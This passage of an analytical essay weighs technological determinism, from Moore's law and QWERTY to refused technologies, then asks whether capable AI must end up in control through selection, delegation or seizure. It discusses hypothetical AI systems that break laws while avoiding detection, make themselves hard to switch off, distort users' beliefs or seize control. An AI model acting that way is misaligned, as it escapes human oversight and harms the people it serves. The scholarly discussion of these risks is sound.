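MacKenzie complained that hardly anyone had studied what caused the trend. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) took up the problem and found several laws that had replaced one another. In Moore's 1965 version, the number of components doubled every year. In his 1975 version, it doubled about every two years, which reduced growth over a decade from 1,024-fold to about 32-fold. Moore lowered the rate because he expected a new kind of memory chip to leave designers little space to save through clever layout. The new chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed sooner than he had predicted. His graph also had no chips from 1965 to 1968, when none on sale came close to the technical limit. Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, reprinted the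 graph for a wider public in 1977 without explaining the gap, which made progress look smoother than it had been.

Moore's law only partly supports MacKenzie. Moore's 1965 prediction for 1975 can't have been self-fulfilling, because hardly anyone relied on it. Moore later said that even in 1975 he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it." Yet the prediction proved quite accurate, so physics and the hope of profit were enough to start the trend. Expectations mattered more afterward. From the late 1970s, memory chip density doubled about every 26 months for nearly two decades, and Mollick thinks that standard products and foreign competition did much to keep the pace so regular.

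MacKenzie notes that many confident predictions about technology fail, and that the material world limits which trends can last. Nobody could have made steam engines double in power every two years by forecasting it. But expectations can set a pace and direct money toward one option when others would have worked. Christianity Today's *Machines and Us*, a review of his work, mentions the laser gyroscope, an aircraft navigation instrument that became the industry's main choice largely because people expected it to, and not because it was better than its competitors.

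### Early accidents and the urn

Path dependence is a second reason to doubt that the course is fixed. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David calls a sequence of changes path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example is the typewriter keyboard layout.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its metal typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so over the next six years he kept rearranging the letters to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the QWERTY layout. They moved the R to the top row, which let a salesman impress customers by typing "TYPE WRITER" from a single row. Success was still far from certain at the start of the 1880s, when there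 were probably no more than about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Some rivals had no typebars to jam, and came with a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

According to David, touch typing decided the outcome. It arrived late in the 1880s, and its pioneers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most employers had, so growth in the number of either QWERTY typists or QWERTY machines increased demand for the other. Retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could by then change a keyboard cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

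A simple model named after the mathematician George Pólya illustrates the feedback. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance that the next draw is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same probability, and so does one of each, since red-blue and blue-red each have a probability of 1/6.

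The pattern holds for any number of draws. A particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has a probability of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever order the colors come in. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two gives:

P(k reds in n draws) = 1 / (n + 1)

After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is therefore equally likely. The share of red balls settles as drawing continues, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100%. In *History Matters*, Hand recommends having each student in a class run the urn once on a spreadsheet. The students will all see the share settle, but at different values.

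Early draws have far more influence than later ones. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. The thousandth draw changes the share of red by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. If technologies behave like this, people have the most influence at the beginning, when they know least about what they are choosing.

The simple urn rarely ends with nearly all the balls one color. That takes stronger feedback, where the leading color's chance of being drawn exceeds its share of the urn. One color then takes over almost entirely, but nobody can predict which. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that an economy can get stuck in this way with a technology that is not the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

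Hand applies the urn model to nuclear reactors. The US Navy had studied light-water reactors for submarines, which gave them a head start over gas-graphite and heavy-water designs. To represent this, he gives light water four balls and each of the other two designs one, then runs ten simulations of 30 draws each. Light water finishes first in nine of the ten runs, with an average share of 64%, compared with roughly 70% in reality. But Hand chose the size of the head start arbitrarily, and the model leaves out cost and efficiency, so the simulation shows only that a head start could have been enough for light water to dominate.

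A determinist can answer that the urn represents two equally good technologies. If each red ball is slightly more likely to be drawn than each blue one, red's share in the simple urn eventually approaches 100% whatever the early draws were, though this may take an enormous number of draws. Accidents have lasting effects mainly where the alternatives are about equally good or the feedback is strong.

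*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputes David's QWERTY example, finding "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932. David had relied on Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a 1956 US government study that failed to confirm the Navy's result and found QWERTY at least as efficient. Later work, up to the 1970s, showed little or no advantage for Dvorak.

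The failure of the standard example matters because good replacements are scarce. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a 2009 experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for laboratory markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the almost trivial claim that the past influences the future from the much bolder claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them.

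Liebowitz and Margolis's objection weakens the bolder claim that markets can choose the worse technology. It does much less to weaken the claim that either keyboard could have won. If the two are about equally good, nothing about the keyboards themselves determined which would win.

Path dependence only partly supports the view that the course of technology depends on choices. Typists and employers all chose freely, but nobody chose QWERTY for the world. David describes today's buyers as free agents whose behavior remains in the grip of events they have forgotten. On this account, technology could have developed differently even if nobody had the power to direct it. An open course is also hard to forecast. Someone in 1880 might have predicted that offices would settle on one keyboard, but had no good way to tell which.

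### Technologies that people refused

Deliberate refusals are better evidence that people can choose. Barnett and colleagues, the Mechanize founders, judge such cases by whether the technology had a substitute that worked about as well for nearly the same price, and whether it offered a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They think people can delay or regulate a technology that has no substitute and offers such an advantage, but cannot forgo it.

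Human cloning is perhaps the clearest case of people refusing to pursue a technology. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from the cell of an adult sheep. Over the following years dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called on states to prohibit human cloning. Safety was another reason to hold back, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Researchers in Shanghai reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so the biological obstacles have shrunk, but no case of a cloned person has been confirmed.

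The refusal of biological weapons was less complete. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969, and the treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States also had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

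Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, after a fight over its cost, noise and effect on the atmosphere, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France flew Concorde commercially from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the planes entered airline service. The American decisions may only have delayed wider supersonic travel, since President Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to repeal the overland ban.

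Countries made different decisions about nuclear power. American utilities were already canceling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs had risen and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors closed in 1990. Germany shut its last three in 2023. France, with much the same technology available, gets most of its electricity from reactors. Some Americans have since changed their minds. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if its owner restarts it.

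A determinist can explain all four cases, but they looked different to people who didn't yet know how they would turn out:

| Technology | Substitute, as a determinist would see it | Advantage, as a determinist would see it | How it looked beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Ordinary reproduction and fertility treatment | Slow, since a clone takes as long as anyone to grow up | A way for some infertile people to have a genetically related child |
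| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for states that had them | Slow and unreliable in battle | A cheap means of mass killing for states without nuclear weapons |
| Supersonic airliners | Ordinary jets | A few hours saved at a high price | Airlines reserved well over a hundred in the 1960s |
| Nuclear power | Coal and gas | Small, once plants proved expensive and slow to build | In the early 1970s US officials expected about a thousand American reactors by 2000 |

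Drago calls the determinists' position unfalsifiable because they judge how useful a technology was from what happened to it. If people refused it, they conclude that its advantage can't have been decisive. The complaint is fair, because the Mechanize founders don't say how good a substitute must be or how large an advantage counts as overwhelming, so they can decide both after seeing the result.

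Determinists cite nuclear weapons as a technology that people couldn't forgo because it had no substitute. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today, although many more countries could build the bomb, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. A determinist might explain that America's allies could do without their own bombs because the American arsenal protected them. That is probably true of several allies, but it means that nuclear weapons did have a substitute. Determinists can therefore easily adjust what counts as a substitute to fit the outcome.

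The cases still give determinists some support. None of the four is a clear example of people giving up something that had no substitute and would have brought a large advantage within a few years. Capable AI seems to fit that description much better than Concorde did, so a worldwide refusal to build it would be harder than any refusal in the table. Refusing to let machines decide the most important matters may be easier, since a country could use the same machine as an adviser and leave the decision to a person. The next section considers whether such a country could keep up with one that lets the machine decide.

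### How far competition narrows the choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. Anyone who studies a single workshop or design will find people bargaining and making choices. Over centuries and across whole societies, the range of outcomes looks narrower, because societies that adopt weaker arrangements lose ground in economic and military competition, and either copy their rivals or disappear. Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. On his account, determinism is a matter of degree, since people have more freedom where competition is weak.

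Years earlier, MacKenzie had discussed a case that fits this view well. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. With record-playback, a machine repeated the recorded movements of a skilled machinist. With numerical control, it followed a program that management supplied. An engineer who had worked on both explained that record-playback let the machinist control speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control gave those decisions to managers. Manufacturers chose numerical control. The historian David Noble concluded that capitalists had put domination ahead of profit.

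MacKenzie agrees with Noble that there was a choice but thinks it was less free than Noble claimed. A firm that sacrificed profit for control over its workers would shrink or fail unless something protected it from competition. Military funding protected American toolmakers for a while, but many of them later lost out to Japanese manufacturers, who wanted profits just as much but cared less about controlling their workers.

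Both methods would have automated the work, but they left different people in charge of it, so an observer could have correctly predicted automatic machine tools without knowing who would control them. Competition also didn't reward the manufacturers who had taken the most control away from their workers.

How much room competition leaves for choice depends on how large an advantage a technology gives and how quickly. If one of two equal economies adopts a technology that makes it grow 2% a year faster, it will be twice the size of the other after about 35 years, which gives the second country a generation to look for an alternative or negotiate a treaty. If the difference is 30% a year, it will be twice the size in under three years. The view that the course depends on choices is therefore consistent with expecting AI to have the smaller effect, but people who expect the larger one have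 reason to doubt it.

### Changing the order of inventions

People who can't stop a technology may still be able to decide what comes before it. Writers on AI call this differential technological development. It means speeding up technologies that protect people or offer a better alternative, so that they arrive before the dangerous ones or soon enough to compete with them.

Drago's main example, in his 2025 reply to Mechanize, is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Then people noticed what burning them did to the climate, and governments and investors supported solar and wind power before either could compete. Prices fell as production grew. If each doubling of total output cuts the price by 20%, roughly the historical rate for solar panels, the price after ten doublings is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original. The subsidies paid for the early doublings,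 which made later growth more likely.

The determinist's test rests on the assumption that a substitute either exists or doesn't, but renewable energy became a substitute because people paid to develop it. This is a better answer to the test than the charge that nobody can refute it.

But Drago overstates the success. He writes that renewables supply close to half of all electricity, but the world figure for 2024 was about 32%. The change also took decades, and emissions kept rising for most of that time. His other examples are the Moon landing and modern AI itself, which he says came decades early because Google published its research on the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit. In all these cases people sped something up, rather than holding back a profitable technology until a safer one was ready.

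Drago wants to speed up AI that helps a person complete a task instead of replacing the person. He thinks this is possible for two reasons. First, very few people can advance the most capable models, so it matters what they agree to work on. Meta, he writes, reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer to a single researcher by another $500 million. Second, people who fear that automation will make them useless should pay well for tools that keep them competitive, and a product with many individual customers can improve faster than one that a few large companies buy. He suggests AI models that learn from one person's knowledge and work only for that person, which his own company is developing. He also suggests models that small groups can afford to run themselves, and superhuman tools for narrow jobs, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

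The comparison with energy is weakest here. A solar farm and a coal plant sell the same electricity, so the cheaper one can replace the other. An AI system that needs a person beside it isn't the same product as one that works alone, and the Mechanize founders' point about a thousand robots cleaning a thousand rooms still applies. Drago admits he can't guarantee success. He also thinks the opportunity may not last, because people who have lost their incomes to automation can't buy tools to compete with it.

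Events since 2025 have probably shortened the time available. Part of his argument was that AI agents were still so clumsy that tools for assisting people were the better product, and agents have improved quickly since. But few workers have yet handed a whole task over to AI, so the market for AI that assists people is still large.

### What legislators thought they could do

Telling people that a trend is inevitable could help to sustain it by discouraging them from opposing it. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warns that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology may see no point in fighting something they think they can't stop. MacKenzie gives the example of the steady improvement in the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Some people disliked this trend because it might tempt a government to strike first at an enemy's forces, but they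 often felt unable to oppose it because they assumed that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* looks for a similar effect in the US Senate. It covers 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In it, Rachel Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. By one of her counts, ten of sixteen witnesses came from the technology industry, though she also gives the total as 21. She then grouped passages of testimony, most about three lines long, by broad theme and wrote notes on how the speakers understood AI.

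Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers. The study attributes his doubt to a belief in inevitability.

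The method is good for identifying ideas the speakers shared, but weaker for showing where those ideas came from or what they caused. The study gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each idea appeared, and it has no record of what the senators believed before the hearings. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the image from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal also kept trying to regulate the technology, though he had given up on a pause. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license from an independent body to develop advanced AI models.

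Governments that share the same belief have likewise adopted different policies. *The Stories We Govern By* cites a 2022 comparison of official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they had different cultural, political and economic visions for it and set out on different paths. The comparison also describes a kind of lock-in, in which investments have to earn returns and governments feel bound to keep their promises. *The Compulsory Imaginary* states that its kind of analysis can't show whether readers believed the essays by Altman and Amodei.

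A small calculation shows when such a belief should matter. Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to race or hold back. Each values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A developer who thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3. If both developers put *p* below that, both will race, and each will take the other's behavior as proof that its doubts were justified. Convincing both that the other is likely enough to hold back would lead them to hold back instead.

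If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is the better choice whatever a developer believes the other will do, so reassurance will not help. The developers would hold back only if somebody changed the payoffs, for example with inspections and penalties. Nobody has measured this value for AI, but the Mechanize founders write as if it were 5, and Drago as if it were closer to 3.

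## Whether capable machines must end up in control

Even if the determinists are right that very capable machines were always going to arrive, those machines would not necessarily decide the largest matters, because ability and authority often belong to different people. A finance minister may understand less economics than her advisers, but she sets the budget. The imaginary observer of 1863 assumed a one-in-ten chance that capable machines would end up in control. Anyone who thinks that outcome was nearly certain needs a further argument.

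Writers on AI offer three arguments that capable machines will end up in control. The first is that the machines that spread best will prevail, whether or not anyone likes them. The second is that people will hand their decisions to machines to keep up with rivals who have already done so. The third is that machines with aims of their own will seize control. Writers often combine these arguments, but each depends on different assumptions.

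### Selection

Butler's letter already described machines as evolving, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the idea its modern form. It starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Web browsers meet them. Users left Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology. AI models meet them too, since companies build many kinds, base new models on old ones, and adopt some far more widely than others.

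Hendrycks adds that competition may be strong enough to override developers' intentions, and that the machines that spread fastest will tend to be selfish. By "selfish" he means that a machine, whether or not it wants anything, behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, as a cuckoo does when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest.

Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The rival's AI has all the law-abiding AI's options and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy the rival. An AI that runs half the office is also more likely to survive budget cuts than one that staff can easily switch off. If such machines also outperform people at everything, Hendrycks thinks people could lose control of their future without anyone choosing to.

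Even a small advantage adds up if it lasts. Imagine that firms run by machines start with 1% of a market, so that their odds against all other firms are 1 to 99. Each year those odds grow by the same factor, 1 + s. After *t* years:

odds = (1 + s)^t / 99

Machine-run firms have half the market when the odds reach 1, which gives:

t = ln 99 / ln(1 + s)

Machine-run firms take about 232 years to grow from 1% to half of the market if *s* is 2%, and about 25 years if *s* is 20%. In the faster case, they have only 6% of the market after ten years and 28% after twenty, but 71% after thirty. Starting with a share a hundred times smaller, a hundredth of 1%, only doubles the time at 20%, to about 51 years.

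The calculation assumes that the advantage never shrinks, although other firms would have a strong incentive to copy whatever produces it. It also leaves out customers who would pay extra to deal with people. Most importantly, it assumes that nobody changes the rules. If a government introduced a tax in year 15 that canceled the 20% advantage, machine-run firms would stay at about 13% of the market indefinitely. Even a large market share wouldn't by itself put machines in control, since people could own all the machine-run firms.

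The step from selection to selfishness is the hardest to defend. Lewontin's conditions also hold for bread and bicycles, and neither has ever threatened to take over. What spreads depends on what the surroundings reward, and for a commercial product the surroundings consist largely of people: customers, managers, courts and regulators. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how a trait becomes more or less common. When copies are faithful, it reduces to:

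change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait each machine has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*. Suppose half of all AI systems cut legal corners. If each leaves 1.2 copies for every one left by a law-abiding system, their share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. If fines and lost customers reduce the figure to 0.8, their share falls to 44.4%. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one to expect.

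Hendrycks draws evidence from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The later program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and it was stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand. Developers accepted that loss in exchange for better performance. This is evidence that competition can lead developers to sacrifice safety, but a program that is hard to understand isn't necessarily selfish. Hendrycks also acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument relies on.

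Choosing which machines to copy may not be enough to keep people in control. One objection is that breeders similarly choose which dogs have puppies, and thousands of years of breeding haven't put dogs in charge. But selection can bring unwanted traits along with the intended ones. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. People can also select only for what they notice, so an AI that merely seems useful may spread as well as one that is.

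In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this problem. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. This is the risk that users will come away with distorted beliefs, adopt value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

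AI developers have long used such ratings in training, so customers could be selecting for machines that weaken their own judgment. But a rating given on the spot doesn't show what someone would choose on reflection, and developers can train on things other than ratings. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some people may simply want to defer. The breeder has real power, but it depends on whether the breeder can recognize a harmful trait and is in a position to reject it.

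### Delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even to machines that are not selfish and do exactly what their users ask.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another, easier to overlook, is that both need people's work to run. Coffee reaches the shops without anyone having to order it done because coffee drinkers have money, and most of them have money because they work. They note that labor's share of US output stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments have also needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights.

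If AI does the work instead, employers and governments depend much less on people. Strikes lose their force, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Competition would also push firms to let AI choose their investments and suppliers, because a company that waits for a person to approve each decision could fall behind one that doesn't. As people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to keep in others. For example, companies that profit from automation could spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion.

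People might stay rich while losing influence over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

The claim about competition holds only where checking a machine's decisions costs more than it saves. Suppose a machine makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 decisions, and each mistake costs the firm $50,000. The average loss is $50 per decision, so a human reviewer who catches every mistake and costs $20 per decision saves the firm a net $30. If the machine improves to one mistake in 5,000, the average loss falls to $10, which is less than the reviewer costs. Better machines therefore give firms a reason to remove people. But a firm counts only the losses it has to bear, so a law that made it pay for damage to others could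 keep the reviewer in place much longer.

It is harder to show that people will lose all influence once nobody needs their work. People often keep their property and legal rights even when others are more capable. Someone who inherits a company may be unable to run it, but the managers still work for her. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians still court them. If wages fell to nothing, profits would still belong, under current law, to people or the organizations they control.

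Kulveit and colleagues reply that rights depend on whoever enforces them. Governments have seized property and revoked rights within a few years, but even the worst regimes have relied on people, who could eventually stop cooperating. Machines that did the policing might not stop cooperating. A legal power can also lapse in practice through disuse. British monarchs may still in theory refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708.

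Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test, because their governments can raise money without much work from their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, makes this comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has used oil money to provide citizens with jobs and services but has given them very little political power. These citizens' situation looks more like relative disempowerment.

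Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy when an oil company made the first big discovery off its coast in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the money. So citizens who already hold power can keep it when their government starts getting income from something other than their work. Norway is an incomplete test, though, because it has always needed its workers for everything besides oil.

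### Seizure

Of the three, the idea that machines will seize control is the most familiar from fiction. For this to happen, machines would have to become far more capable than people, probably by improving their own designs, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Their aims would also have to conflict with what people want, and people would have to be unable to stop them. Resources and freedom from shutdown would help with almost any aim, so defenders of the argument expect machines with very different aims to seek both.

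The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a recent defense of this view. The group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected in 2025 that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It thinks auditing and monitoring will help while machines are close to human level, but argues that relying on them afterward would be like using an ordinary secure web connection to protect yourself from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. The group would rather avoid making such an enemy by building machines whose aims don't conflict with people's.

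Critics doubt that AI will become an enemy. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, accept that AI poses risks but reject the idea that it is turning on people. The fullest alternative view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they consider it similar to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect controlling it to make up a growing share of people's work. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on an AI system are external, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

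The two sides disagree about whether such limits would hold against a machine that can talk to the people who maintain them. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent AI to be able to influence bureaucracies. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Experiments can begin to test that prediction. Even if it is right, it doesn't weaken the argument from delegation, because people don't need to be persuaded to accept help they asked for.

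### Slow organizations and public resistance

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will change society over decades, however fast the technology improves. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organizations have to adopt them. Institutions are especially cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. The two researchers had earlier compiled about 50 examples of software used to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Caution can be sensible. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

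The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of them started without waiting for a hospital or law firm to approve. These figures are little evidence about control, since someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. But they do show that people can bypass the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to slow adoption.

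In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces their new research organization, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the view for a time of much stronger machines. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that human and organizational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. For example, even if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials still take years.

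They use the term "technological determinism" only for the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, which they find among both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. But they don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent, and they want to find out whether drug testing can be made faster too.

Slow change doesn't determine where the process ends. In the market example, machine-run firms with a 2% advantage take nine times as long as those with a 20% advantage to reach half the market, but both get there. The delay gives people time to change the rules, which helps only if they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than that of 2025 and admit that they don't know what comes after it. Slow adoption also offers little protection from criminals. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that an attacker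 can do harm without waiting for any organization to change how it works.

Jedlička thinks that people are likely to use the time. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People might even act before the machines arrive, in which case a forecast of machine dominance could help prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of very powerful AI change society enough to redirect the technology.

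These examples are stronger evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička admits that such revolts often had only brief effects, and that suppressing one can strengthen the existing order. He also expects the European Union and China to regulate AI more tightly than the United States. Such differences would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely, but they would also let the least cautious country put competitive pressure on the others. His critique doesn't rule out disempowerment, and he gives no probability for it.

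### What would show control passing

Disagreements between people and machines are the best evidence of who is in control, since formal titles may prove little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The second condition matters because people can leave decisions to a machine for years and still be able to take them back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before it is gone, and suggests following the same systems over long periods.

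Several signs would be worth tracking, though each could have another explanation:

| What to track | What would suggest that control is passing | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How often people overrule machines | They rarely do, even in cases where later reviews find that the machine was wrong | Reviewers are overworked or poorly trained |
| Whether an organization can manage without its AI | A ministry or bank can't function with the AI switched off | Ordinary dependence, as on electricity |
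| Whether people can take a decision back | Officials or owners order a change and can't get it carried out | Bureaucratic delay, or sabotage by other people |
| Whether votes and spending affect outcomes | Large changes in what people want no longer change what governments and firms do | A small group of people has taken control |

A failed attempt to take a decision back would be the strongest evidence that machines were in control, because it would rule out the possibility that people agreed with the machine. Ordinary economic statistics are a poor guide because relative disempowerment could come with prosperity. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who saw low unemployment and rising pay in jobs exposed to AI as consistent with a normal technology, but those conditions are also consistent with relative disempowerment.

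The largest set of measurements, from Sharma and colleagues, concerns private life. The most common severe risk they found was distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Others regretted sending messages it had drafted for them. Moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, and the mix of those users may have changed.

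Two of the four people who wrote the study also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they suggest how private habits might have wider effects. Before machines compete with people on their own, people who rely heavily on AI may outcompete those who don't. More and more important work could then reflect values that nobody quite holds. This is still conjecture, and the survey's finding that few workers hand over whole tasks suggests that any such shift is at an early stage.

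Evidence about AI's role in the most important decisions is mostly anecdotal. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also says that in April 2025 people suspected AI had produced President Trump's new tariffs, because four popular models recommended much the same calculation when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied it. Even if a model calculated the tariffs, Trump decided to impose them, and he paused most of them a week later.

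## What Samuel Butler wrote in 1863, and whether he meant it

In 1863 Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand, about 90 miles from Christchurch. For evidence he had only a few impressive machines and a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In a newspaper letter signed "Cellarius," he applied Darwin's ideas about living things to levers, clocks and steam engines. Over the next nine years he contradicted the letter in the same newspaper, expanded it into part of a novel, and told Darwin that he had never meant it seriously. Some readers still treat it as a prophecy. Urbanomic's short profile *Samuel Butler* credits him with concluding that artificial intelligence would be the next step in evolution.

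### The argument of the letter

Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his New Zealand journalism, contains the full text. Without the jokes, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines develop far faster than animals and plants. The simple lever has already led to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of its day.
2. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which will one day serve machines as intellect has served humans.
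3. People tend machines and improve them because it is in their interest, and more people spend their lives doing so every day.
4. Machines will therefore come to surpass people, and in time they will rule them.

Faster development doesn't guarantee that machines will overtake people. A ten-year-old grows faster than her parents but doesn't end up twice their height. Butler's argument requires machines to keep improving until they surpass people, and he expects this because people profit from the improvement. That was a reasonable forecast of what machines would be able to do. Steam engines already had governors, which cut the flow of steam when an engine ran too fast, and manufacturers already used machines to make other machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, quotes an 1844 novel in which the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli called machines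 making machines "the mystery of mysteries."

Butler's step from machines surpassing people to machines ruling them is much weaker. It relies on a comparison with horses and dogs, which people both surpass and rule. But he himself noted that machines differ in an important way, because usefulness to people plays the part among them that natural selection plays among animals and plants. If people keep only the machines that serve them, they should end up with better servants. Butler didn't answer this objection until 1872, and Hendrycks's argument from selection faces it too.

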